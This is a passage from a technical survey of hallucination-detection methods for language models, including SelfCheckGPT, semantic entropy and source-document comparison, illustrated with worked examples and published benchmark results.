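| Dataset | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 without splitting or chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAGS (news summaries) | 0.58–0.64 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.73–0.77 | 0.64 |
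| TofuEval (dialogue summaries) | 0.21–0.22 | 0.82–0.95 | 0.33–0.36 | 0.29 |
| FalseSum (altered summaries) | 0.53–0.62 | 0.86–0.95 | 0.68–0.73 | 0.47 |
| PubMedQA (biomedical answers) | 0.31–0.51 | 0.89–0.98 | 0.46–0.67 | 0.43 |

HallDetect misses few hallucinated responses, but it raises many false alarms. On TofuEval, nearly four out of five flags were wrong. On QAGS, the NLI model alone had a precision of 0.83 but caught only 52% of the hallucinated summaries. HallDetect's higher recall could come from the splitting or from the chunks, since the study changed both at once. Its advantage over simple methods isn't consistent. On PubMedQA, embedding similarity between document and answer reached an F1 of 0.60, well above HallDetect's lowest result.

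### Counting unverifiable claims

FActScore and HallDetect both treat an unverifiable claim as a failure, but other rules are possible. The next table applies three of them to the Valsted biography and to two other imaginary texts. Each score is the share of claims that the rule counts as correct.

| Unverifiable claims | Valsted: 1 supported, 2 contradicted, 1 unverifiable | Text X: 2 supported, 4 unverifiable | Text Y: 3 supported, 1 contradicted |
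|---|---|---|---|
| Count as errors | 1/4 = 25% | 2/6 = 33% | 3/4 = 75% |
| Neutral (half a point each) | 1.5/4 = 38% | 4/6 = 67% | 3/4 = 75% |
| Left out | 1/3 = 33% | 2/2 = 100% | 3/4 = 75% |

The Valsted score changes only moderately, but text X goes from far below text Y to a perfect score. Excluding unverifiable claims from the score rewards a model for making them.

Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues measured how true background information scores when metrics count unverifiable claims as errors. They scored summaries by people and by five language models with four claim-based metrics, including FActScore and SAFE. When the only evidence was the source document, the human summaries scored higher on four of five datasets. The exception was SciNews, where people explain research papers to a general audience. There, the human summaries scored 0.689 and the models averaged 0.741. This difference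 disappeared when the metrics could also use web pages, which suggests that the human writers had added explanations that were true but not in the paper.

Published metrics also differ in what they leave out, so their scores aren't directly comparable. FActScore's human scores penalize a model for facts that are irrelevant to the prompt. PerplexityAI often copied irrelevant search results, and its score would rise from 71.5% to about 85% if those facts didn't count. SAFE leaves out irrelevant facts, but *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) cites an objection from VeriScore's developers that SAFE's filter also discards many checkable claims. VeriScore itself leaves out opinions, metaphors and hypothetical statements. No document could settle these, so leaving them out is easier to justify than leaving out the cello claim, which Valsted's letters would settle.

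It is better to keep the categories separate. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) does this for descriptions of city neighborhoods that a model writes from a short brief. It labels whether each claim could have come from the brief and, separately, whether the claim is correct. A neighborhood's name that is correct but missing from the brief counts as recall, while an unsupported number of transit stations counts as hallucination. For the Valsted biography, "one supported, two contradicted, one unverifiable" is more informative than any of the percentages.

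This requires a comparator that can recognize unverifiable claims, which is difficult for NLI models. Kang and colleagues compared their UNV score with human labels in English and Chinese. The score's AUC-PR for finding unverifiable content was 0.72 for whole sentences, against 0.61 for guessing, and 0.27 for single facts, against 0.25 for guessing.

### When the document or the search is at fault

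A high score shows only that the source document supports the text. The text may still be false if the document is wrong. Min and colleagues examined 30 PerplexityAI claims that annotators had marked as unsupported. One was that the film *Kick* had won its director several debut awards. A table on the Wikipedia page listed one such award, but a sentence on the same page mentioned several. A program that retrieved only the sentence would have accepted the false claim.

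Source documents also go out of date. An old page will still support the claim "She holds the world record" long after someone else has broken the record. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues therefore label each claim in their Japanese benchmark as of a stated time and against a fixed set of web sources, in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026). They argue that a factuality score depends on both the time and the sources, and that earlier benchmarks have left at least some of these conditions unstated.

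A page about the wrong person is worse, because it can make an accurate text look thoroughly false. If a program searched for Inga Valsted and found a page about a namesake born in Malmö, it would mark the true birthplace as contradicted. Kang and colleagues had their annotators confirm that each generated biography was about the right person. A program that finds pages by name needs to check the pages in a similar way.

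A checker sometimes misses evidence because it is outside the source document. Three of the 30 PerplexityAI claims had wrong labels, typically because the person's own page didn't mention the fact. For example, Zamfir Arbore's page doesn't mention that he worked for the newspaper *Românul*, but the newspaper's page does.

Missing evidence can still be a good reason to reject a claim. PerplexityAI listed the 1934 film *Cleopatra* among the actress Julia Faye's notable films. Her Wikipedia page doesn't mention the film, and the film's page doesn't mention her. A notable role would probably appear on at least one of them, so the annotators had reason to doubt the claim. An encyclopedia could much more easily omit whether someone played the cello.

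### Accepting a claim because it is true

A language model asked whether a document supports a claim may instead judge whether the claim is true, even when it is given the right passage. Peisakhovsky and colleagues (2025) found this in a study of four models, the best of which, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached an F1 of only 0.67. They examined 150 errors that each model missed, and the most common type was correct information that the source text didn't contain. For example, one source text described a Japanese spacecraft landing on an asteroid, and the summary correctly named the asteroid as Ryugu.

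In a follow-up test of the explanation, annotators replaced true details missing from the source with similar but false ones. For example, if a summary correctly placed a protest in London but the source named no city, they could substitute another British city. The source supported neither city, so a checker that looked only for support should have treated them the same way. GPT-4o had missed all the original details, but it detected 88.1% of the false replacements.

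People can overlook unsupported details too. Peisakhovsky and colleagues used a language model to suggest possible errors in 500 summaries that an earlier dataset had labeled as consistent with their sources. After reviewing the suggestions, they found errors in 128 of the summaries.

The four models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. GPT-6 Sol missed few of the hallucinated responses in the test by Liu and colleagues, though that result doesn't separate true additions from false ones. How much the habit matters depends on the task. An encyclopedia editor might not mind a true addition, but in a summary of a patient's record, a diagnosis that the record doesn't contain is an error even if it is correct. The more serious risk is that the checker has learned the same falsehood as the model that wrote the text, in which case it may accept a false claim that the document doesn't support.

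## Scoring a text against other samples from the same model

When there is no source document, a pairwise metric puts other samples from the model in its place. The simplest version has four steps:

1. Produce the output that needs checking.
2. Draw $N$ more samples with the same prompt.
3. Run the comparator on each sentence or claim in the output, using each sample in turn as the comparison text.
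4. Average the results for each sentence or claim.

SelfCheckGPT works this way. Manakul and colleagues produced the main response at a temperature of 0 and drew 20 samples at a temperature of 1. Temperature controls how random the draws are. The software raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1, so a temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. If a model assigns 60% to Turin, 35% to Milan and 5% to Rome, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to about 74%, 25% and 0.5%, and a temperature near 0 gives Turin nearly 100%. The main response is therefore close to the model's most probable text, and the samples show what else it could have written.

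The method needs only text, so it also works with commercial models that don't reveal their token probabilities.

### SelfCheckGPT's five scores

Three of the five versions share one formula. For sentence $r_i$ of the main response and samples $S^1, \dots, S^N$, the score is

$$S(i) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} d(r_i, S^n)$$

where $d$ measures how badly a single sample supports the sentence. A score near 0 means that the samples agree with the sentence, and a score near 1 suggests a hallucination. The versions differ in how they compute $d$.

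| Comparator | $d(r_i, S^n)$ |
|---|---|
| BERTScore | 1 minus the BERTScore between $r_i$ and the most similar sentence in the sample |
| NLI model | The contradiction probability, computed without the neutral class |
| Prompted language model | 0 if the model's verdict is that the sample supports $r_i$, 1 if it is that it doesn't, 0.5 for any other output |

The question-answering version counts matches. If $N_m$ samples give the same answer to a question as the main response and $N_n$ give a different one, the simple score is $N_n/(N_m+N_n)$. Manakul and colleagues replace it with a calculation based on Bayes' theorem. They start from even odds that the sentence is true, and assume that 80% of answers match if it is true and 80% differ if it is false. The score is then

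$$S(i) = \frac{4^{N_n}}{4^{N_m} + 4^{N_n}}$$

With 8 matches and 12 mismatches, the simple score is 0.6 and this formula gives 0.996. It turns a modest majority among 20 samples into near certainty, which is justified only if the assumed 80% is about right and the answers are independent. The final version also weights each sample by the estimated probability that it contains an answer. The program averages the result over all questions about a sentence.

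The n-gram version doesn't compare texts one by one. It pools the samples and the main response, and estimates the probability $\tilde{p}$ of each word from how often it occurs in the pool. The simplest variant, which uses single words, scores a sentence by its rarest word:

$$S(i) = \max_j \left(-\ln \tilde{p}_{ij}\right)$$

This score has no upper limit. It is the cheapest of the five to compute, because it needs no second model.

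### Scoring the four claims

The table compares the four claims in the Valsted biography with five other samples. It gives the share of those samples that lack each claim, which is the score a perfectly accurate prompted comparator would produce. It also gives the single-word score, based on the 96 words in the six texts.

| Claim | Truth | Samples with the claim | Share without it | Rarest word (count) | Single-word score |
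|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: born in Aarhus | True | 5 | 0 | "was" (5) | 2.95 |
| B: died in Oslo | False | 1 | 0.8 | "Oslo" (2) | 3.87 |
| C: lighthouse opened in 1931 | False | 5 | 0 | "1931" and others (6) | 2.77 |
| D: played the cello | True | 2 | 0.6 | "cello" and others (3) | 3.47 |

Both scores correctly put B first, but they put the true claim about the cello second and give no reason to doubt the false opening date. The single-word score makes the date look slightly safer than the true birthplace because sample 2 happens to leave out the word "was". A user who flagged every claim with a share above 0.5 would catch one of the two errors and raise one false alarm.

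SelfCheckGPT scores a passage by averaging its sentence scores, which gives 0.35 here. The average is a reasonable summary of the biography's stability, but it hides the difference between a claim found in every sample and one found in a single sample.

A short calculation shows what the share measures. Let $p$ be the chance that a fresh sample supports the claim. Each sample adds 0 to the total with probability $p$ and 1 with probability $1-p$, so the expected score is

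$$E[S] = p \cdot 0 + (1-p) \cdot 1 = 1 - p$$

The claim's truth can affect the score only through $p$, so the method works only to the extent that models repeat true claims more often than false ones. More samples give a better estimate of $p$, but they don't help detect a false claim such as the opening date, for which $p$ is close to 1.

$p$ should be higher for true claims. Manakul and colleagues compare two unfinished sentences, "Lionel Messi is a" and "John Smith is a". Messi probably appears many times in a model's training data, so the model gives "footballer" a high probability and "carpenter" a low one. The name John Smith doesn't point to a particular person, so many professions are about equally likely and each sample may have a different one.

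Comparator errors distort the estimate. If a comparator recognizes 90% of the samples that support a claim but also accepts 10% of those that don't, the expected score is $0.9 - 0.8p$. It then ranges from 0.1 for a claim that every sample supports to 0.9 for a claim that none support.

### Averaging over all pairs

Another approach is to measure how well the samples agree with each other. Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, draws five samples at a temperature of 0.7 and splits each into a set of claims. If samples $j$ and $k$ have the claim sets $A_j$ and $A_k$, their agreement $J_{jk}$ is the number of shared claims divided by the number of different claims in the two sets together:

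$$J_{jk} = \frac{|A_j \cap A_k|}{|A_j \cup A_k|}$$

The hallucination score is 1 minus the average over all pairs of the $K$ samples:

$$s = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{j<k} J_{jk}$$

Five samples make ten pairs. Samples 1 and 2 of the Valsted biography contain five distinct claims in total and share two of them, the birthplace and the opening date, so their agreement is 2/5, or 0.4. Samples 2 and 4 share those two claims and the cello, three of four in total, so their agreement is 0.75. The average agreement over the ten pairs is 0.495, so the score is 1 − 0.495, or 0.505.

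This number applies to the whole prompt, so every biography the model writes for it gets the same score. It also doesn't show that the place of death is the least stable claim. *Generating with Confidence* (2023) distinguishes an uncertainty score $U(x)$ for a prompt $x$ from a confidence score $C(x, s)$ for one response $s$. Both come from the same table of pairwise similarities. Averaging one sample's similarities to all the others gives that sample's confidence score, and averaging the confidence scores of all the samples gives the all-pairs figure.

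In the example, sample 4 has the highest average agreement with the others (0.56) and is the only one that doesn't mention where Valsted died. Choosing the most typical sample would therefore remove the confabulation, though the wrong opening date would remain.

Cherif tested the all-pairs score on 600 responses from four small models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The AUROC was 0.638, well above guessing but too low for the score to be very useful by itself.

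### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy also scores a prompt, but it groups the samples by meaning and measures how widely they are spread over the groups. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced it because ordinary entropy treats every wording as a separate outcome. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France has a 50% chance of answering "Paris", 40% of "It's Paris" and 10% of "London". The entropy over wordings is 0.94, the same as if the second answer were "Rome". Grouping the two Paris answers lowers the entropy to 0.33.

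The first step is to sample answers from the model. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) draw ten at a temperature of 1. They draw one more at a temperature of 0.1 and try to predict whether that answer is correct.

The second step is to group the samples. Two answers belong together if each entails the other. The comparator is given the question along with both answers, since "Paris" alone isn't a statement and can't entail anything. The program takes the answers in order and compares each one with the first member of every existing group. An answer that matches none of them starts a new group.

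The third step is to compute the entropy. The probability of a group $c$ is the total probability of the answers $s$ in it, and the semantic entropy is the entropy over the groups:

$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} P(s \mid x) \qquad SE(x) = -\sum_c P(c \mid x) \ln P(c \mid x)$$

The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, which shrinks as the answer gets longer. Farquhar and colleagues therefore use the average log-probability per token and rescale the group probabilities to add up to 1. When token probabilities aren't available, the "discrete" version uses the share of samples in each group instead. The two versions performed about equally well.

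Suppose ten answers to "Where did Inga Valsted die?" consist of six for Bergen in various wordings, three for Oslo and one for Odense. The discrete semantic entropy is

$$-(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.90$$

in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The lowest possible value is 0, when all the answers mean the same, and the highest is $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$, when no two do. A value of 0.90 is about what two and a half equally common answers would produce.

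Semantic entropy would be the same with six answers for Oslo and three for Bergen. It shows that the question is risky, but it doesn't favor any answer. Scoring each answer by the share of samples that lack it would at least rank the answers from most to least common, with 0.4 for Bergen, 0.7 for Oslo and 0.9 for Odense.

The first paper, by Kuhn and colleagues, used a different formula, which averaged the groups' log-probabilities with equal weights. For the same split, that formula would give 1.34 if each group's probability were its share of the samples. Values from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable.

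The number of groups provides much of the information. Kuhn and colleagues drew ten answers per question from OPT, an early open model with 30 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the answers fell into an average of 3.89 groups when the model was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. The number of groups gave an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.83 for semantic entropy. On CoQA, where the model answers questions about a passage, the scores were 0.66 for the number of groups and 0.77 for semantic entropy.

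The entropy score depends on grouping answers correctly by meaning, because wrongly separating answers that mean the same raises the entropy of a stable answer. In a check of 300 hand-labelled examples, the NLI model used by Kuhn and colleagues was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) reports lower figures on another dataset. When a human rater judged that all the answers to a question meant the same, an NLI model put 89% of the pairs together and a prompted language model 80%.

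### How well semantic entropy predicts errors

In their main test of semantic entropy, Farquhar and colleagues used five datasets and six open models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families. The questions covered trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and school mathematics. The models answered in one sentence without a supporting passage, and GPT-4 marked the answers against reference answers. The table gives the average AUROC over the 30 combinations of dataset and model.

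| Method | What it uses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Spread of the samples over meanings | 0.790 |
| P(True) | The model's own probability that its answer is true, after seeing its other samples and some marked examples | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | Spread of the samples over wordings | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | A classifier trained on the model's internal state and marked answers | 0.687 |

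Grouping by meaning accounts for the difference of about 0.10 between semantic and naive entropy. Semantic entropy was consistent across model families and sizes, with averages between 0.78 and 0.81. It needs no labeled examples, whereas the trained classifier did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset.

LLaMA 2 was asked about the function of STARD10, a protein that transfers lipids. Its main answer wrongly described the protein as a regulator of the mTOR signalling pathway. Other samples gave it a role in the cell's skeleton, in meiosis or in lipid metabolism. Because the samples disagreed, semantic entropy was high and the method caught the error, even though the lipid metabolism sample was partly right.

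Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for confabulations, but the test counted every wrong answer as an error, including mistakes the model made consistently. They therefore regard 0.790 as a lower bound on how well semantic entropy detects confabulations. That figure is more relevant for a user who wants to catch any kind of error.

Newer models have given weaker results. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested discrete semantic entropy on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with seven datasets. The AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.62, and on four of the datasets it was within about 0.02 of the 0.5 expected from guessing.

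The two tests differ in how they grouped answers as well as in the model. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by the similarity of their embeddings, with a cutoff between 0.80 and 0.95, and did not check for entailment. Changing a number in an answer barely changes its embedding. In one of their examples, the model answered December 15, 2021 when the correct date was December 15, 2022. If other samples had given the right year, this method could easily have grouped them with the wrong answer. The grouping method may therefore explain some of the weak results. Cherif, who did group by entailment, also had a poor result, but with much smaller models. Semantic entropy tended to be slightly higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and even after Cherif reversed the scores, the AUROC was only 0.527.

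### Turning claims into questions

Semantic entropy suits answers that make a single point. Two biographies of the same person almost never mean exactly the same thing, so each would form its own group and the entropy would always be high. Regenerating one sentence at a time doesn't solve this. Farquhar and colleagues found that the new sentences often covered a different part of the person's life, such as family in one sample and profession in the next.

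They therefore turn each claim into questions that the claim would answer:

1. A language model splits the text into claims.
2. For each claim, a language model writes six questions.
3. The original model answers each question three times, in as few words as possible.
4. The program computes the discrete semantic entropy of the three answers together with the original claim.
5. The claim's score is the average over its six questions.

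For claim B, one question might be "Where did Valsted die?" If the answers are Bergen, Copenhagen and Oslo, then counting the original Oslo, two answers are Oslo, one is Bergen and one is Copenhagen. The entropy is 1.04, and the maximum for four answers is 1.39. For the opening date, the model would probably answer 1931 each time, giving an entropy of 0.

This approach can avoid the false alarm about the cello. Three of the five biographies leave the instrument out, but a model asked which instrument Valsted played can't write about something else instead. If it answers "cello" each time, the entropy is 0 and the claim isn't flagged.

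Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. The biographies contained 150 claims, 45 of them wrong. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than either asking GPT-4 whether a claim was likely to be true or using a version of P(True). When the user rejected up to about 20% of the claims, semantic entropy also left the most accurate set. When the user rejected more, P(True) was slightly better. With only 45 errors from a single model, small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

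The main source of error was writing the questions, some of which missed the point of the claim. If more than half of the answers to a question were refusals, the program set the entropy to its maximum, so a claim that GPT-4 wouldn't discuss looked like a confabulation. A looser grouping rule also affected the scores. It put two answers together if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other.

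### Keeping degrees of similarity

Grouping forces a yes-or-no decision on every pair of answers. "Bergen" and "a village outside Bergen" go into separate groups, just as "Bergen" and "Copenhagen" do. Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, replace the groups with a table of similarities, which they build from NLI scores. After scaling the table so that its diagonal adds up to 1, they compute its von Neumann entropy, a measure from quantum physics:

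$$VNE(K) = -\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i$$

The $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the table $K$, which add up to 1 as probabilities do. For two answers with similarity $a$, the eigenvalues are $(1+a)/2$ and $(1-a)/2$. Unrelated answers ($a = 0$) give an entropy of 0.69, the same as two separate groups, and identical answers ($a = 1$) give 0. A similarity of 0.9 gives 0.20, so a small difference in meaning adds little uncertainty. Nikitin and colleagues prove that semantic entropy is a special case of their measure and report better results across 60 test scenarios.

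Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, also drop the strict groups. They argue that semantic entropy becomes less effective as newer models write longer sentences, because it doesn't measure how much answers differ within a group or how far apart the groups are. Their score builds on a method that estimates entropy from the distances between nearest neighbors. EigenScore, as described in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026), measures the volume the samples span in embedding space.

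Pawar and colleagues' results for GPT-5.4 suggest that using degrees of similarity can help a great deal on some tasks. The graded score in the table is a von Neumann entropy computed from embedding similarities.

| Dataset | Semantic entropy | Graded score |
|---|---|---|
| Finance and law questions | 0.507 | 0.538 |
| Ambiguous questions (AmbigQA) | 0.623 | 0.629 |
| Financial summaries | 0.492 | 0.750 |
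| Questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) | 0.624 | 0.668 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD) | 0.481 | 0.549 |
| Questions on long documents | 0.620 | 0.620 |
| Handwritten cheques | 0.500 | 0.774 |

The average rises from 0.55 to 0.65, mostly because of the summaries and the cheques. This gain may not hold for other models. With answers from GPT-4.1 mini, the graded score reached only 0.468 on the summaries and 0.581 on the cheques.

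Pawar and colleagues also tested corrections for meanings that a small sample misses. One, the Good–Turing estimate, multiplies the number of groups by $N/(N - n_1)$, where $n_1$ is the number of groups with a single member. For the split of 6, 3 and 1, it estimates 3.3 meanings where the program found three. The corrections made almost no difference with GPT-5.4, since they have little to correct when every sample falls into one group.

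### Choosing a temperature

If the temperature is too low, the samples are nearly identical, so even an invented detail looks consistent across them. *HACK* (2025) found more wrong answers with low semantic entropy at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1. If the temperature is too high, the model also makes mistakes about things it normally gets right. Kuhn and colleagues got the best AUROC at 0.5, a compromise between these two problems, and noted that earlier work had used 1 for its baselines.

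Later results suggest that the exact sampling temperature often matters little. Farquhar and colleagues did not find their method particularly sensitive to how they drew the samples. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026), a small Llama model answered TriviaQA questions at three temperatures. SelfCheckGPT's AUROC rose from 0.842 at a temperature of 0.6 to 0.874 at a temperature of 1, while semantic entropy's stayed between 0.816 and 0.826.

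On some tasks the temperature matters much more. Pawar and colleagues tried five temperatures with a classifier that combines disagreement between samples with token probabilities. Its AUROC on AmbigQA fell from 0.700 at a temperature of 0.5 to 0.461 at 1.2, while its AUROC on HotpotQA rose from 0.634 to 0.706 over the same range. Anyone with a few dozen marked answers from the intended task could use them to rule out a bad temperature, though probably not to find the best one.

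### How many samples, and at what cost

A few samples are often enough. Manakul and colleagues used ChatGPT as the comparator in SelfCheckGPT and measured how closely the ranking of its passage scores matched the ranking of human ratings. The Spearman correlation was 0.783 with 20 samples and 0.764 with 4. The n-gram version needed the most samples before it stopped improving, probably because it has to estimate word frequencies.

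Four samples work well for ranking whole passages because errors in the sentence scores partly cancel out in the average. Scoring a single claim takes more samples. If each sample has probability $p$ of lacking the claim, the share of $N$ samples that lack it has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. For $p = 0.5$, that is 0.25 with 4 samples and 0.11 with 20. A claim that appears in 90% of a model's samples has about a one in three chance of being absent from at least one of four.

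In other studies, the useful number of samples was around ten. *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (2025) found that two consistency methods improved as samples were added, up to about 11. Pawar and colleagues tested six sample counts between 3 and 20 on six text datasets. Ten samples gave the highest average AUROC, but the best number varied by dataset.

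Tasks with many possible outputs may need more samples. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) had GPT-4o write programs for 175 coding problems and grouped the programs that behaved the same. The average semantic entropy rose from 1.22 with 5 samples to 2.23 with 30, where it began to level off. Part of this increase occurs because the entropy of $N$ samples can't exceed the logarithm of $N$, a limit that rises with $N$. A threshold chosen with 5 samples is therefore wrong for 30.

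Generating the samples usually takes the most computation. Checking one short answer against ten samples means running the model 11 times. The comparisons can also add up. Checking one output against $N$ samples takes $N$ comparisons per claim, while comparing all pairs takes $N(N-1)/2$, or 45 for ten samples and 190 for twenty. Semantic entropy often needs fewer, because the program compares each new answer with only one member of each group of answers with the same meaning. If all ten answers mean the same thing, nine comparisons are enough. Kuhn and colleagues note that their NLI model could compare a pair in less time than the main model took to generate one token.

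Using a language model to make the comparisons is more expensive. Manakul and colleagues compared each of 1,908 sentences with 20 samples, which required 38,160 verdicts. They estimated the cost at about $200 with GPT-3 and $20 with ChatGPT at the prices of the time, or roughly 84 cents and 8 cents per passage. The question-based method for biographies is even more expensive because it requires 18 new answers for every claim.

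*Decoding Memories* (2025) describes a system that saves money by reusing parts of earlier responses when samples overlap, instead of generating the same text again. Lower temperatures produce more overlap and so cost less, but they also hide uncertainty. The paper uses a temperature of 0.8 as a compromise.

### False alarms from harmless variation

Samples can differ for reasons other than errors, and in long texts the most common reason is omission. A hundred-word biography leaves out most of what the model could have written about the person. If each sample includes different facts, a metric that counts missing claims scores the difference as disagreement. This is especially likely for minor true details, since they are unlikely to appear in every sample.

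Answers can also differ in precision. Farquhar and colleagues asked LLaMA 2 when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and some answers gave 1 October 1998 while others gave only 1998. The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so two-way entailment put them in separate groups. Semantic entropy wrongly marked the answer as a confabulation, while naive entropy didn't.

The looser grouping rule from the biography test would put these answers together, but it can also group answers that contradict each other. Suppose the answers are "1998", "1 October 1998" and "3 May 1998", in that order. Both full dates entail the first answer, so both join its group, and the program never compares them with each other. The entropy is 0 even though the two dates conflict. Under strict two-way entailment, the answers would form three groups.

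SelfCheckGPT treats precision differently because it checks only whether the samples support the response. Samples that give the full date support a response that gives only the year, but samples that give only the year don't support a response that gives the full date. A flag is more defensible in the second case because nothing in the samples confirms the day.

An NLI model can give a low similarity score to two answers that convey the same fact in different forms. *Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models through Multi-Dimensional Responses* (2025) gives the example of a question about how many students became heroes. One response was "These three became heroes" and another listed three names. Both give the number as three, but their NLI similarity was only 0.015. A language model that reads the question might do better, since it can count the names.

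Some questions have several correct answers. AmbigQA lists 6, 7, 12 and 15 as correct answers to the question of how many jurors sit in a criminal trial, because the number depends on the jurisdiction. A model could give a different correct number in each sample, which would produce high semantic entropy. Naming the jurisdiction in the prompt would remove that variation, and asking only for a year would do the same for the BSkyB question. But users can't narrow a question this way unless they already know why the answers might differ.

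## Both kinds of metric tested on the same texts

To measure what a metric loses without a source document, a study should keep the generated texts and the comparator the same and change only the comparison text. Manakul and colleagues did this in 2023 with passages by GPT-3, and Kang and colleagues did it in 2024 with biographies by the multilingual model BLOOMZ-mt. Both models are outdated and made far more mistakes than current ones, so the exact figures no longer apply to current models. Studies from 2026 cover newer models and more tasks, but they compare the two kinds of metric less directly.

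### GPT-3's biographies

Manakul and colleagues started with WikiBio, a dataset of opening paragraphs from Wikipedia articles, mostly about people. They ranked the articles by paragraph length and picked 238 at random from the longest fifth, to avoid very obscure subjects. GPT-3 then wrote a Wikipedia-style passage about each subject. The passages averaged 185 tokens and contained 1,908 sentences in total.

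Annotators labeled 516 of the sentences (27%) as accurate, 631 (33%) as having minor inaccuracies, and 761 (40%) as major inaccuracies, meaning that the whole sentence was invented. In 32 passages, every sentence was a major inaccuracy. Two people labeled 201 of the sentences, and the worse label counted when they disagreed. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.60 for all three labels and 0.75 when the two inaccurate labels were combined.

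With these labels, guessing gives an AUC-PR of 0.73 for finding inaccurate sentences and 0.27 for finding accurate ones. The two raw values therefore can't be compared with each other. A simple correction is to divide the gain over guessing by the largest gain possible. For an AUC-PR of $A$ and a guessing level of $A_0$, the share of the possible gain is

$$G = \frac{A - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. The best version of SelfCheckGPT, with ChatGPT as the comparator, had an AUC-PR of 0.934 for inaccurate sentences and 0.671 for accurate ones, or 76% and 55% of the possible gain.

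For whole passages, this version's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.783 with the averaged labels. The best correlation was 0.578 for scores based on GPT-3's own token probabilities, and 0.356 for scores based on those of another model, LLaMA.

### Replacing the samples with Wikipedia

A further test used the opening paragraph of the subject's Wikipedia article instead of the 20 samples, with the same comparators. Each table cell gives the result with the samples, then the result with Wikipedia.

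| Comparator | AUC-PR, inaccurate sentences | AUC-PR, accurate sentences | Correlation, whole passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.820 / 0.813 | 0.442 / 0.492 | 0.582 / 0.587 |
| Question answering | 0.843 / 0.842 | 0.481 / 0.520 | 0.611 / 0.573 |
| Single-word frequencies | 0.856 / 0.804 | 0.585 / 0.405 | 0.647 / 0.287 |
| NLI model | 0.925 / 0.912 | 0.661 / 0.716 | 0.741 / 0.788 |
| Prompted language model | 0.934 / 0.936 | 0.671 / 0.731 | 0.783 / 0.859 |

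The prompted language model gained the most from Wikipedia because it was the best of the five comparators at judging support, so it could make the most use of a correct text. Wikipedia made almost no difference to detecting inaccurate sentences overall. But when Manakul and colleagues left out the 32 wholly invented passages and looked only for major inaccuracies in the rest, Wikipedia raised the AUC-PR from 0.532 to 0.653. Guessing gives 0.297 on that task, so the share of the possible improvement over guessing rose from 33% to 51%. When GPT-3 invented an entire life story, the samples probably differed so much that no document was needed to detect it. An invented sentence in an otherwise reasonable passage is harder to find from samples alone.

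The NLI model improved less, and it became slightly worse at finding inaccurate sentences. Because SelfCheckGPT's NLI score has no neutral class, it is close to noise when the comparison text doesn't mention a fact. Averaging over 20 samples removes some of that noise, but with a single paragraph there is nothing to average. This is probably why a more trustworthy text helped only modestly.

BERTScore hardly changed. Since it barely registers a wrong year or number, a more accurate comparison text is of little use to it.

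The question-answering version had a lower passage correlation when it used a Wikipedia paragraph instead of the 20 samples, although it got slightly better at finding accurate sentences. The correlation probably fell because one paragraph contains answers to fewer of the generated questions than 20 passages do, so the answering model has to guess more often. A wrong guess also matters more, because it decides the result for that question instead of being a small part of the evidence.

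The single-word version's performance fell sharply, which Manakul and colleagues attribute to having too little text to estimate word frequencies. The method scores a sentence by its rarest word in the pooled texts. Suppose the pool shrinks from 21 passages to one passage and one paragraph, totaling 300 words. Almost every sentence in the passage will contain a word that occurs only once in the pool. These sentences will all get the same score, ln 300 or about 5.7, which depends more on the length of the two texts than on their content.

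The test probably understates the value of a good source document. An opening paragraph leaves out much of the full article, so it did not support some accurate sentences. The prompted comparator also returned only one verdict per sentence when it used that paragraph, whereas using 20 samples gave each sentence a graded score.

The comparator mattered at least as much as the comparison text. The prompted language model did about as well with samples (0.783) as the NLI model did with Wikipedia (0.788), and much better than BERTScore did with Wikipedia (0.587). A good comparator may therefore detect hallucinations better without a source document than a poor one does with it.

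### BLOOMZ biographies labeled by hand

Kang and colleagues generated five biographies per prompt with BLOOMZ-mt, the largest open multilingual model at the time. They compared each biography either with the person's full Wikipedia article or with the other samples for the same prompt, using the same NLI model for both. For the human evaluation, one author per language checked a small set of English and Chinese texts (111 sentences and 102 single claims) against Wikipedia.

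The sentences were long, averaging nearly five facts each. Wikipedia supported 35% of these facts and contradicted 15%, and the other 50% could not be verified against it. A sentence counted as factual only if the article supported every fact in it, so few sentences qualified. The table gives the results for ENT (the highest entailment probability), the best automatic score that needed no training on labeled hallucinations.

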